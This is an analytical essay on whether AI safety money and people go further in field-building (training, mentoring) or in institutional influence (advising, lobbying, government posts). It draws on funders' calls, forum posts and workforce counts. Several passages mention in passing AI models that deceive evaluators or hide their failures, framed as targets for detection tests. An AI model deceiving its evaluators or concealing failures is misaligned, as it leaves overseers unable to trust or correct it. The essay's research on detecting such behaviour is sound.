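# Field-building and institutional influence as strategies for AI safety

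## Two ways to spend people and money on AI safety

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior nobody intended. The people who work on it, and the donors who fund many of them, disagree about where additional people and money should go. One option is field-building, which means recruiting, training and mentoring newcomers, and funding and connecting the people already in the field. The other is institutional influence, which means the ability to affect decisions inside governments, companies or international bodies by holding positions there, advising, lobbying or applying outside pressure.

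A funder might be able to afford either ten places on a training programme or two policy advisers, though these numbers are invented and real prices vary a good deal. The places go to ten recent graduates, who spend a few months working under experienced researchers. Some would have entered the field anyway, and some will leave for other work. Those who stay because of the programme may need years before they produce anything useful. The advisers start at once, writing memos for a minister's staff and commenting on draft rules, but much of that work may come to nothing if the government soon falls. In either case, the funder wants counterfactual impact, the difference an action makes compared with what would have happened without it. This can't be observed directly, because nobody can see how the same graduate's career would have gone without the programme, or how the same rule would have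 read without the memo.

A graduate faces a similar choice about how to spend a career. *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026), a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes both paths. A would-be researcher takes machine-learning classes, reads the papers and applies to a fellowship such as MATS, which runs research training in Berkeley, California. Someone aiming at policy might study economics and political science, volunteer on a political campaign and apply for a policy fellowship. The government path is not necessarily quick. An 80,000 Hours guide from September 2023 described a standard track, on which a recruit enters at a fairly low level and climbs, and a specialist track, on which people move in and out of government through think tanks, companies and universities. Some people land a post where they can make a difference straight away, but the guide advised against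 planning on it.

Strictly speaking, the person who runs a research fellowship is doing field-building, not the graduate who takes part in it. Few people seem to want to run one. According to 80,000 Hours, one round of a policy fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy drew thousands of applications, but the institute heard from only a few qualified candidates for a job helping to run it.

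### What the work covers

People in this field often say they care about the "long-term impacts" of AI. The phrase misleads newcomers because it refers to how long the consequences would last, not how soon they would begin. *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, an overview written around the start of 2022, applies the label "longtermist" to work motivated by concern for AI's very long-term impacts, and notes that this overlaps heavily with work on "transformative" AI. *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, a call for applications from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a philanthropic funder, uses "transformative" for progress that changes civilisation at least as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Such progress could come soon. The funder's *Request for Proposals*, a separate call for governance projects,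 gave 15 years as an example of how soon AI might cause catastrophic harm, either because malicious people misuse it or because humans lose control of systems that act on their own. It excluded governance work with no major bearing on global catastrophe, so a project about errors in hiring software would normally be ineligible, however worthwhile it was.

The boundaries are still unclear. One reader of the 2022 overview wished it had made clearer that long-term concerns do not always motivate the work and institutions it listed. The reader said such concerns motivated very few people at CSET, a Georgetown University think tank on security and technology, but most or all of the staff at some other organisations. The overview's author agreed. Anyone measuring the field therefore has to decide whether to go by what people work on or by why they do it, and the totals will differ.

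Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems do what people intend and on detecting when they do not. AI governance is research and practice on the rules, norms and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. For example, a technical researcher might look for a test that detects when a model is deceiving its evaluators, while a governance researcher might ask who should have to run that test and what should happen if a model fails it.

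AI governance work ranges from fairly abstract thinking to administrative work. *The longtermist AI governance landscape* starts with strategy research, which sets goals such as reducing the pressure on developers to cut corners to stay ahead of rivals. Tactics research looks for plans to achieve those goals, such as practices that let outsiders verify what a developer says about its own systems. Policy development turns a plan into a precise request, advocacy gets the request to the right person at the right time, and civil servants or company staff carry it out. Practical knowledge also informs research, since a researcher who knows what an official could sign will write a different proposal.

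Field-building and institutional influence can each involve both technical research and governance. A funder can train governance researchers, and a government that wants to test AI models needs technical staff. Testing is a borderline case. Coefficient Giving lists model evaluation both among the fields where it wants to build capacity and under "technical AI governance".

### Who does the work

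Six kinds of actor recur in the debate.

- University centres, such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, do research and teach, while student groups on many campuses recruit undergraduates.
- Non-profit research groups do similar work outside universities: Redwood Research and Apollo Research on technical safety, METR on measuring what AI systems can do, GovAI on governance.
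- Philanthropic funders pay for much of this. Open Philanthropy, the largest, took a new name on 18 November 2025; as Coefficient Giving (2025) explained in its announcement, it grew out of a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Longview Philanthropy and EA Funds also make grants.
- Training programmes supply the courses and fellowships of the training pipeline, the sequence through which newcomers become working researchers or policy staff. MATS is one; BlueDot Impact, which teaches online, is another.
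- Government institutes, often called AI safety institutes, test advanced models and advise the state on their risks. Britain has the AI Security Institute and the United States the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They employ safety researchers and policy teams, and they are also among the institutions that everyone else is trying to influence.

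Most published arguments for field-building come from people who fund it or do it. 80,000 Hours describes itself as a field-builder and receives money from Coefficient Giving, so when it calls field-building badly neglected, it is recommending its own work. It may still be right, and it has seen more of the hiring problems than most. Arguments for institutional influence have the same problem, because the people who know what happened in a ministry are usually those who tried to influence it.

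### Influence from inside and from outside

Political scientists distinguish between inside and outside lobbying. Tresch (2021), in *Outside Lobbying*, defines inside lobbying as direct interaction with policymakers, such as contacting public servants, sitting on an advisory board, presenting research to a government or giving evidence at a parliamentary hearing. Outside lobbying influences policymakers indirectly by mobilising public opinion, through tactics such as press releases, petitions, strikes and demonstrations. In elections, interest groups can do both. *Lobbying, inside and out*, a theoretical paper on how such groups affect reforms, counts advertising to voters as outside lobbying and contributions to decision-makers as inside lobbying.

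AI safety needs a wider notion of "inside" than this, because its supporters also take jobs in the institutions they want to change. An official who tests models at a government institute works on the inside without lobbying anyone. In *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026), a co-founder of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, describes a spectrum that runs from employees of such institutes, through organisations that deal with officials and rarely with the public, to groups that campaign openly. The co-founder says about 70% of CeSIA's own work consists of private memos and letters, each addressed to one policymaker. The co-founder also warns that several distinctions which tend to go together don't always do so. When the campaign group ControlAI briefs a member of parliament, it uses an insider's method, but with a legislator and fairly visibly.

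The inside route has dominated so far. Transformer's news article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) reported that most of the movement's advocates worked at frontier developers, in government or at think tanks, and that protests and other highly visible campaigns had emerged in the previous two years. Groups such as PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful systems, now argue that quiet persuasion relies too much on industry's goodwill.

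General research on lobbying does not show that either route is inherently more effective. De Bruycker and Beyers (2019), in *Lobbying strategies and success*, combined media analysis with more than 200 interviews about 78 European Union proposals. Outside lobbying led to success when a lobbyist's position had popular support in media debates and when the lobbyist worked in a coalition with other organised interests. An AI safety group working alone with an unfamiliar message would meet neither condition. Tresch found in a literature review that most interest groups use both routes, although some scholars think that going public can damage a group's private access. The CeSIA co-founder concedes, however, that press attention to AI risk may have created much of the access that insiders later used.

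### Where the strategies overlap

Suppose a funder pays for a six-month fellowship in AI policy, and one of the fellows joins a ministry and drafts a rule on reporting AI accidents. The fellowship began as field-building but looks a lot like institutional influence by the time the rule takes effect.

Grantmakers often find it hard to separate field-building from institutional influence. Coefficient Giving tries to distinguish "capacity-building" from "object-level" work such as research itself, but admits that the line "can be fuzzy" and expects many grants to include some of each. Its governance call, which closed on 25 January 2026, also offered money for fellowships and courses, including ones that teach serving officials about advanced AI. It also counts books, documentaries and podcasts that contribute to public discussion of AI as capacity-building. A documentary about AI risk could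 draw a viewer into research or change a voter's mind, and the filmmaker can't choose which.

Work aimed at influence can also build the field. 80,000 Hours points out that an academic who mostly does research may still train dozens of students. Policymakers may first learn about AI safety from an influential bill or white paper. People who draft and argue for a policy learn how policy works, even if the proposal fails.

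So the choice is almost always about which strategy to emphasise. The two compete at the margin, over this year's grant, a particular person's next job, or whether an experienced researcher spends a free afternoon mentoring a student or briefing an official. Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at the funder, writes in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026) that the funder's capacity-building team granted over $150 million in 2025 and has 11 staff, a third of its grantmaking capacity on AI. Two field-building organisations estimate that training programmes will turn out around 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 fellows of any other kind. Programmes that mostly train researchers will be slow to supply ministries with staff. A commenter on Bergal's piece thinks the balance is already moving, with much of the effort now going to policy researchers, operations staff and communicators.

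Sometimes a funder also has money for influence but can't find the people. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* lists policy advice and advocacy in important but neglected countries among the gaps it would like to fill, and attributes such gaps mainly to a lack of promising applications. A funder in that position can't just hire the two policy advisers. It may have to train them first, or persuade someone already doing good work elsewhere to move.

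### From the 2000s to 2026

The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was founded in 2000, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. For most of the 2000s, only a handful of researchers at such places studied the dangers of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy began funding the subject in 2015, and 80,000 Hours counted a few dozen people working on it full time in 2017. BlueDot Impact started in 2021. Around the start of 2022, *The longtermist AI governance landscape* guessed that about 60 people worked on AI governance out of concern for the very long term.

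OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, Britain set up its AI Safety Institute the following month, and the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. President Trump rescinded the Biden order in January 2025. By 2025, more than a thousand people worked full time on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. In 2026, EA Funds announced that it was closing its Long-Term Future Fund and opening a Transformative AI Fund because it expected a lot of philanthropic money to arrive soon. On 6 and 7 July 2026, the United Nations held a global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva.

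### What evidence could favour either strategy

For training, the most useful evidence would come from studies that follow participants for years and compare them with similar people who did not take part. If nearly everyone in both groups ends up in the field, the ten places made little difference. Evidence of shortages also matters, because training one more person adds less when each job already attracts hundreds of good candidates. For influence, the best evidence is a document whose wording changed after somebody intervened, especially if the change survives the next government and alters what officials or companies do. The histories of other fields can show whether experts or political access came first. Estimates of when very capable AI will arrive, which people in the field call timelines, matter for both strategies, because a trainee who needs five years can't help much with a decision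 due in two.

None of this allows a direct comparison, and it's hard to see what could. A training programme produces careers, an adviser at best changes a decision, and there is no agreed way to convert one into the other. Nobody can randomly assign governments to receive good advice. Much inside work is also confidential, so outsiders cannot check it. Under *The invisible side of AI governance*, a commenter who works in the same French circles doubted that CeSIA had caused the outcomes it partly took credit for, and the author replied by pointing to the few that the public could check, or soon would be able to. Results can also be counted twice, since the training programme and the policy team will both report to their funders whatever the fellow who joined the ministry achieves there.

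Large funders have not solved the problem either. Coefficient Giving says that for goals such as lowering the probability of catastrophe, formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants is less informative, so it relies more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking. Bergal has made grants in both technical safety and capacity-building and strongly favours capacity-building, but she writes that she has no rigorous method for comparing it with direct work and offers her intuitions instead.

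## Theoretical arguments for training researchers and for seeking influence

A funder that can't measure whether training or influence does more good has to rely on argument. Most of the reasoning is in four texts from 2017 to 2022, by, in turn, a recruiter, the head of a research centre, a grantmaker and a legal scholar. The texts are mainly about AI governance, and all were written before the release of ChatGPT, at a time when governments paid much less attention to advanced AI.

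### Flynn's case for waiting

Carrick Flynn's *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017) is the earliest of the four. Flynn, who recruited for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and managed its AI strategy programme, kept meeting talented people the field could not immediately use. He attributed this to a shortage of one unusual kind of research. The biggest questions in AI strategy, such as whether one AI project will pull far ahead of the rest or how rival states could come to trust each other's promises, were too poorly defined to hand to a competent economist or lawyer. Somebody first had to break them into parts that ordinary methods could handle. Flynn called this "disentanglement research" and saw the philosopher Nick Bostrom as a model of someone good at it.

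Flynn argues that disentanglement yields questions that specialists can study, and that their answers give the field a strategic direction, which leads to concrete recommendations. Only then can large numbers of people usefully work on getting policies adopted, so a shortage of people who can do disentanglement leaves everyone at the later stages with little to do. He also thought the shortage would be hard to fix. He had tried disentanglement himself and failed, and the only good predictor of success he knew of was having succeeded before. That leaves it unclear whom a training programme should admit or what it should teach them. One commenter suggested a quick filter, a one- or two-page essay on an under-defined question, arguing that graders could dismiss most entries within a paragraph or two.

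In the other half of the post, Flynn warned against pushing policies too early. He didn't know whether governments should tighten or loosen intellectual-property law for machine learning, set up a national AI laboratory, or make developers pay for accidents regardless of fault. A wrong guess could be hard to reverse, because it is difficult to pass a law soon after people have lobbied for its opposite, and arms races are easier to start than to stop. Ordinary political instincts also seemed unreliable, since he had heard thoughtful people tentatively argue that openness and antitrust law might do harm in this case. He was willing to recommend only that governments fund safety research, commit to using AI for the common good, and avoid arms races. He tentatively added joint research projects between governments, based in fairly neutral countries.

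Flynn therefore advised most people to take influential positions immediately, especially in the US federal government, and to save most of their influence until the direction became clear. But influence is hard to save. Officials earn trust by giving useful advice on current decisions, and someone who spends years declining to recommend anything may not be consulted when the important decision comes.

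The post is now labeled "No longer endorsed". Neither the post nor its comments give a reason, and a reader who asked for an update three years later got no visible reply. Flynn's later career offers only hints. CSET's staff biography, *Carrick Flynn*, describes him as a research fellow on AI policy and on national security and technology law, and links to work on a concrete policy, multilateral controls on semiconductor manufacturing. He also ran for Congress in 2022. He may have stopped believing in waiting, or he may have decided that the bottleneck had cleared enough for people to act, as he had always expected them to do eventually. Readers can judge the post's reasoning without knowing which explanation is right, but they can't take it as his current view.

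### Dafoe on what research produces

Allan Dafoe, who led the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, gave a different reason for funding research before anyone knows what to ask governments for. In the "asset-decision" model he proposed in 2020, research produces assets that later help chief executives, generals, diplomats, AI researchers or heads of state make important decisions well. These assets include technical solutions and competent advisers whom the decision-makers already trust.

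Dafoe contrasted two views of where the value of research lies. On the "product model", it lies in answering a specific important question. Vaccine research fits this well, since funders pay for it because they want a vaccine. He thought researchers help to keep the model popular, because grant applications do better when they promise something concrete. On his preferred "field building model", most of the value comes from what the work does for the researchers and their field. He estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research lies outside the research product, in five other assets:

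- Research brings people with diverse expertise to bear on AI governance.
- The researchers themselves become more competent.
- People with thoughtful views on long-term risks gain intellectual authority and prestige.
- The field grows, with a wider network, better access to talent, clearer career routes and more capacity to take on junior people.
- Junior researchers get screening, training, credentials and jobs.

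If a grant funds an economist's paper on how countries might share the profits from AI, and no government adopts the proposal, the grant achieved little under the product model. But the economist now knows the subject, has met several treaty lawyers and a treasury official, and can help when the finance ministry needs an opinion at short notice. Credibility and connections count as results of field-building because they determine whether knowledge reaches decision-makers. Dafoe thought that any blueprint for the international control of AI drafted many years ahead would almost certainly fail, but that drafting it would prepare people to write a better one later. He used the post-war attempt to control nuclear weapons as his example, and concluded that experts would need adaptable knowledge and trusted access to the people in power.

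The 80% figure is a guess. Dafoe showed no calculation, and like most advocates of field-building he stood to benefit from it. The model is also hard to prove wrong, because its defenders can point to what the author learned whenever a paper changes nothing. A fair test would check whether officials later consulted the people who had gained these assets, and whether those people gave better advice than whoever officials would otherwise have asked.

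Dafoe still thought that most people should concentrate on producing good research, since much of the authority and training comes from doing that. His estimate therefore doesn't mean that a funder could move 80% of its research budget into networking. In technical AI safety, he put more of the value in the product, though still less than half. He also expected the product to matter more as a governance problem became urgent and required a written solution. If he was right, the share of value outside the product has probably fallen since 2020 on questions such as model testing, where legislators now want draft text.

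### Muehlhauser's missing goals

Luke Muehlhauser led grantmaking on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, and in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) he explained why he found it hard to spend the money. A funder can make a good outcome from advanced AI more likely only indirectly, by paying for intermediate goals such as a particular law or safety practice. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced colleagues and found very little agreement on which would do more good than harm. They even disagreed on whether faster or slower AI progress would lower the risk of catastrophe. Since most regulations and subsidies affect the pace of progress at least slightly, that disagreement makes it harder to tell whether many other goals would help.

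This makes it hard to know whom to fund. If a goal were clearly good, the funder could pay anyone competent to pursue it, whatever their motives. Muehlhauser guessed that only a few thousand people shared his concern for the very long term, and that far fewer had relevant skills. Most of his governance grants therefore went to people without that concern, and without agreed goals he struggled to tell which of their projects would help. It was also difficult to commission outsiders to find the goals, because people who aren't thinking about the very long term approach the same question differently from those who are.

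So the funder supported research into how AI might develop and which goals were worth pursuing, along with work on the few goals it already trusted, including some technical safety research. It also paid for scholarships, training, career advice and professional networks for people who might later affect the outcome. The scholarships and advice are a hedge, because a well-trained person in a good position can pursue whichever goal turns out to be right.

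Hedging helps only if someone eventually works out what to do. Muehlhauser warned that several people, including himself, had tried for years to gain strategic clarity without much obvious success. A commenter on Flynn's post had already asked whether the bottleneck would ever clear. A plan to build capacity until it clears would have no natural stopping point if it never did.

One reader of Muehlhauser's post thought good goals were fairly easy to find. The reader suggested making sure that key decision-makers are well equipped to choose wisely when it matters, which leads to specific policies such as clear responsibility for military purchases of software and AI. Muehlhauser replied that there was a fair amount of unpublished work on goals, but it usually failed to convince anyone who didn't already sympathise with its conclusions. He said even goals as general as the reader's lacked consensus,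 though sometimes the objection was that they wouldn't matter much, rather than that they would do harm. This concession is significant because if a policy is unlikely to do harm, fear of locking in a mistake is no reason to hold it back, and the funder only has to ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

By 2023 Muehlhauser had partly changed his mind. He wrote that much had changed and that he now tentatively thought some policies would improve the odds of a good outcome.

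### Maas's map of approaches

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas tried to make the disagreements easier to see. His *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* (2022) lists 15 approaches, the last left blank for any he had not thought of. Five bear closely on the choice between training researchers and seeking influence. In the table below, the middle column paraphrases his one-line descriptions, and the right-hand column lists what each approach seems to require.

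| Perspective | What it recommends | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Do research until it is clear how to act safely | People who can work on poorly defined questions |
| Network-building | Build a talented, influential community that can advise decision-makers at a critical moment | Training, and careers in government and companies |
| Anticipatory | Make policies today that are explicitly designed for far more capable AI | Advocates, legal drafters and some confidence about future technology |
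| Path-setting | Regulate today's AI in ways that set good precedents | Policy staff who understand current problems |
| Containing | Coordinate so that the most advanced AI comes late or never | Political influence in several countries |

Flynn's advice combines the Exploratory and Network-building perspectives, and Muehlhauser's is similar. The Anticipatory and Path-setting perspectives both favour regulating now, but they rely on different knowledge. An Anticipatory advocate might propose licences for any system that can do a scientist's job, while a Path-setting advocate might start with accident reports for hospital AI and hope that legislators extend the rule later. The hospital rule doesn't require agreement about the distant future, and the people who draft it gain experience and contacts. But it may set the wrong precedent, since reporting rules designed for visible harm to individual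 patients could miss an AI system that hides its failures.

Containing requires the most influence of the five. But someone who thinks training researchers should come first still has a reason to favor it, because a successful delay would give researchers more time.

One commenter identified with ten of the perspectives and said the field should do more or less all of them. Maas agreed that a mixed portfolio probably makes sense under so much uncertainty, but noted that some of the approaches conflict. An Anticipatory advocate would talk openly to policymakers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, while advocates of some versions of Path-setting and Network-building would avoid the subject. If one group warns a minister about AGI while another tries to keep the conversation on hospital software, each may undermine the other. Maas therefore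 distinguished strategic consensus, in which everyone shares a plan, from strategic coherence, in which people with different plans at least avoid damaging each other's work.

His own tentative default included the Exploratory, Network-building and Path-setting perspectives. He was warier of the Anticipatory and Containing ones because they can recommend drastic, hard-to-reverse steps when information is limited, though he would change the mix if timelines were extremely short. He also admitted that his background in governance and international law probably biased him towards regulation.

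### The case for researchers first

To illustrate the argument about premature policy with invented numbers, suppose a proposed law would do 10 points of good if it is the right law and 20 points of harm if it is wrong, because repeal would be slow. If *p* is the probability that it is right, passing it has an expected value of 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above two-thirds. If an adviser is 60% confident in the law, its expected value is −2 points, and more influence makes the expected outcome worse because the law is more likely to pass. If research raises that confidence to 80%, the expected value is 4 points, and more influence helps. On this view, training researchers should come before seeking influence, because influence can do harm until somebody knows which policies to ask for.

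The calculation assumes that nothing happens if the adviser keeps quiet. A commenter on Flynn's post, who claimed an inside view of Washington, disagreed because China already had a national AI strategy, American think tanks were hiring, and policymakers would act with or without advice from people worried about AI's long-term effects. If the adviser's silence would lead to a rival law with an expected value of −5, the uncertain law at −2 is the better choice.

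The commenter had other reasons for starting early. People who make recommendations gain a reputation that helps them later, and public proposals attract critics who can improve them. Early mistakes may also do less harm while people learn from them, provided they are reversible. The commenter admitted that people may not know in advance which mistakes are reversible, and suggested studying the question. The commenter wanted the field to ask how much uncertainty it was willing to accept, and was not calling for immediate action.

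Some of the knowledge researchers need is only available to people who already have access, which also weakens Flynn's sequence of working out the answers before anyone enters government. Another commenter, who had experience of the medical establishment, said that somebody with years inside it could refute the theories of ten clever outsiders in minutes. Governments and AI companies may be just as hard to understand from a distance. Muehlhauser advised most people who wanted to do strategy research to work first in a relevant part of government or at a top AI company, and ideally both.

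Flynn's side can still answer that this doesn't justify every early proposal. It matters how likely the rival law is, how bad it would be, and whether the adviser could improve it without promoting a new law, since getting a dangerous clause deleted may not require a grand strategy.

### The case for influence first

The simplest argument for seeking influence is that research has no effect unless someone uses it. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, an account of the closure of a Washington advocacy group, argues that most governance research is several steps away from something a policymaker could implement. Policymakers have little time to assess strange-sounding technical proposals, so somebody has to turn the findings into a usable policy and get a meeting with them. Large companies can hire former congressional staff as lobbyists, but smaller groups have to earn access through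 persistence and credibility, which takes time even when the research is finished.

Campaigners for regulation add that the main obstacle may be incentives rather than ignorance. Developers who release a model early collect much of the profit, while the public bears much of the harm if something goes wrong. A law requiring an outside audit might remove this incentive, but another paper describing it will not. People can support auditing expensive and possibly dangerous models before release even if they don't know when extremely capable AI will arrive.

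The American government imposed controls on chip exports before strategists had agreed on what to do. In ChinaTalk's interview *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, the former White House official said the controls made sense even for people who don't believe in AGI. Officials had justified them by citing other uses of the chips, such as nuclear weapons and code-breaking. So Flynn was too pessimistic if he thought major AI policies had to wait for a full strategy. But Buchanan was defending a policy he had worked on, and several justifications for the controls don't prove that they reduce the risk from AI. The controls might slow a rival down or lead it to race harder, and avoiding an arms race was one of the few aims Flynn thought safe to recommend.

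Both sides appeal to the fact that early policies are hard to change. Flynn gave it as a reason to wait until the field knows more, and the Washington commenter as a reason to act before others set the direction. It seems to favour waiting only if research is improving the advice fast enough to make up for the laws others pass in the meantime.

Advocates of seeking influence first have a harder time with the details. A minister who accepts that somebody should test AI models will soon want specifics, such as which models to test. An adviser with no research to draw on has to either improvise an answer, which may be embarrassing later, or say that nobody knows yet.

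Agreement on an aim does not produce a workable policy either. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, commenting on a draft of Flynn's post, accepted that arms races were probably bad but said nobody really knew the best way to avoid one. He worried that Flynn's joint research projects might create new opportunities for leaks and make the issue too political. He suggested that governments might instead subsidise existing developers that opened themselves to inspection. Choosing between these options requires people who understand security, inspections and the companies involved.

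### Substitutes and complements

Training researchers and seeking influence compete for people and money, but they are often complements, in the economic sense that having more of one makes the other more valuable.

If a field's effect equals its knowledge multiplied by its influence, ten units of effort split evenly between them produce 5 × 5 = 25, while nine units of research and one of influence produce only 9. A field that starts with eight units of knowledge and two of influence has an effect of 16. One more unit of influence raises this to 24, while one more unit of knowledge raises it only to 18. The more knowledge and influence depend on each other to have an effect, the stronger the case for funding whichever is scarcer. This is one reason to count how many people do each kind of work.

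Multiplication exaggerates how much research and influence depend on each other, though. A company may adopt a safety technique because it makes the product more reliable, even if nobody lobbies for it, and an official with good sense may stop a foolish rule without reading any AI research.

Training researchers and seeking influence compete most for experienced people. For example, a senior researcher who supervises four fellows a year might be offered a two-year post in a ministry. If nobody can replace her, the programme loses eight places, and if half of those fellows would have become researchers only because of her supervision, the field loses four researchers. The benefit of the move depends on how much better her advice would be than the next-best candidate's. If the ministry has another good applicant, she should probably stay. If it would otherwise hire someone who doesn't understand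 the subject, two years of her advice might be worth more than the four researchers.

Reputation can also force a choice between access and independence. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage said he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish, and planned to work on policy research and advocacy at a non-profit. An employee of a frontier developer may see evidence that outsiders can't, but may be less free to publish it, and the public may discount what the employee says about the company. Someone who leaves gains independence but probably loses some of that access.

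Training researchers and seeking influence can help each other, for example when researchers need access to models. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised processors and hundreds of millions of dollars, which universities are not set up to provide. So a university team that has designed a test for deception can't build the kind of system it most needs to study. But a former student of the team who works at a government testing institute could persuade a developer to let the team examine an unreleased model. The team could then discover that its test works on short tasks but fails when the model works alone for several hours, fix the test, and have the new version adopted by the institute.

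In that example, training produced the person at the institute, her position got the team access, and the access revealed a problem the researchers hadn't known about. The better test also gives the institute more authority the next time it advises a minister. However, if the developer grants access only on the condition that it approves whatever the team publishes, the researchers get their data but lose some of the independence that would make people trust the results.

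## Counts and surveys of the workforce

If researchers and people with influence are more useful together than apart, a funder will want to know which group is scarcer. Neither group has an official register. The available figures come from a few people who listed organisations and guessed how many staff each has, and from interviews with employers about the people they struggle to hire.

### The 2025 count

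*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the fullest recent count. It uses full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time workers count as one. McAleese listed organisations and estimated the staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and published work. He calls the final figure for each organisation an intuitive guess. He estimated a total of about 600 FTEs in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as governance and advocacy, up from his 2022 estimates of 300 and 100.

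Of the technical organisations listed, Britain's AI Security Institute is the largest with 50 people, followed by Anthropic with 40. More than half have five people or fewer, and groups that small can't take on many trainees, even good ones.

The non-technical list doesn't show how many people seek institutional influence, because it also counts scholars. Adding up its entries gives 79 FTEs at advocacy groups, 85 at the British, American and European Union bodies that deal with advanced AI, and 20 on the governance teams of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so fewer than 200 people have the main job of pressing for decisions or helping to make them. Most of the others work at think tanks and research centres, though some of them also brief officials. The list includes few field-builders. MATS and Constellation, which mainly support other people's research, are counted as technical organisations,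 and neither list includes BlueDot Impact or 80,000 Hours.

The published totals also contain small inconsistencies. The text gives 629 technical FTEs, 604 of them at organisations still active in 2025, while the table gives a total of 645. The table's rows add up to 629, so 645 is probably the total from before McAleese deleted a duplicate entry that a reader had spotted. For non-technical work, the text gives 49 organisations and 500 FTEs, while the table gives 45 and 489. These differences matter little compared with the guesswork in the individual entries.

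### Why the growth rates disagree

McAleese reports growth of 21% a year in technical FTEs and about 30% in non-technical ones. His two sets of totals imply faster growth. An increase from 300 to 600 technical FTEs in three years is about 26% a year, and an increase from 100 to 500 non-technical FTEs over the same period is about 71% a year.

The lower rates come from curves that McAleese fitted to the whole period from 2010 to 2025. He had no staff records for the earlier years, so he assumed that every organisation had its 2025 staff from the year it was founded. His estimate for 2010 therefore includes 30 technical safety researchers at Google DeepMind, which started that year. This assumption overstates the size of the early workforce and so understates its growth. One reader remembered at most 30 people doing such research in 2015, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed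 that his figure was too high.

The problem is worse for non-technical work. The only organisation on that list in 2010 is DeepMind, with 10 governance staff it almost certainly didn't have yet. Growth from 10 people to 489 over 15 years is 30% a year, so the published rate depends heavily on a starting figure that is an artefact of the method.

The higher rates have a different problem. McAleese's 2025 list is longer than his 2022 list, so comparing the totals counts organisations he had previously missed as new. Sorting the 2025 entries by founding year shows how much this could affect the rates.

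| | Estimate made in 2022 | 2025 list, dated back to 2022 | 2025 list, active in 2025 | Yearly growth between the two estimates | Yearly growth within the 2025 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 386 | 604 | 26% | 16% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 294 | 489 | 71% | 18% |

The growth rates in the last column are too low because they leave out all hiring by organisations that already existed in 2022. The true rates are probably between those in the last two columns. That range is very wide for non-technical work, and the popular impression that governance has grown much faster than technical research could be due mostly to better list-making.

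Another reader noticed that McAleese always revised his estimates for past years upward. In 2022 he thought fewer than 50 technical researchers had been active in 2016, but by 2025 he had raised that estimate to more than 100. The reader argued that if McAleese keeps finding people who have been in the field for years, he must be missing some today as well, and reckoned that the current figure might be 50 to 100% too low, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. But some of the increase came from a change in the model. The 2022 version assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily, so switching to constant staff raised the historical figures even where the list hadn't changed. The revisions alone are therefore weak evidence for an undercount that large.

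The individual entries provide better evidence that the list is missing people. A commenter put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, while the list has 30. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley estimated its technical staff at about 18, while the list has 10. McAleese also leaves out people who work on safety only part of the time, or who do safety work at a university without calling it that. When a forum user, Vaipan, asked for an updated total in 2024, McAleese replied that he suspected academic work had grown faster than the new organisations, in which case the true number could be much higher.

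### How the definition decides the total

An earlier estimate by 80,000 Hours used stricter rules. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) estimated 400 FTEs, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them did technical research. The count excluded people who were still training, engineers whose systems safety researchers might happen to use, and work on other harms from AI, even if that work might help indirectly to prevent a catastrophe.

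Hilton used three methods, and their average estimates for technical safety differed widely even under the same rules, at 196, 267 and 580 people. The highest came from the method that included a share of academic computer science. One of the other two started from McAleese's 2022 figures, so Hilton's estimate of 400 doesn't independently confirm McAleese's matching one. Hilton also estimated that about 800 people worked in supporting roles, but his 90% interval ran from 2 to 2,357.

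80,000 Hours was using a much larger figure by July 2025. Its *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* puts the number of people working on the major risks from AI at a few thousand. The new figure covers a wider set of risks, and not everyone in it works on AI systems that might seek power, so it doesn't show that the field had grown tenfold in two and a half years. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Spending at Scale* lost these distinctions when it turned the few thousand into 2,000 to 3,500 full-time safety researchers. The site's own automated source check then marked the claim as only partly supported.

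Estimates of the AI governance workforce around 2022 vary widely. McAleese found 45 researchers who had tagged their Google Scholar profiles with "AI governance". The overview of longtermist governance described earlier gave a guess of about 60 people doing such work out of concern for the very long term. Hilton's three methods gave averages of 81, 100 and 151 for governance and strategy. McAleese's newer list, dated back to 2022, has 294 people in non-technical work. All of these could be roughly right, since they measure different things.

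The guess of 60 is the only count based on people's motives, and it suggests that few people work on AI's long-term impacts as such. The later totals can't show whether that group has grown, because they include many people with other concerns. For example, McAleese lists 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a member of its staff thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was specifically relevant to governing transformative AI. A funder who thinks motives matter, as Luke Muehlhauser did, would therefore need a much smaller number than 500, though 500 is closer to the right count for a funder who only wants someone competent to draft an incident-reporting rule.

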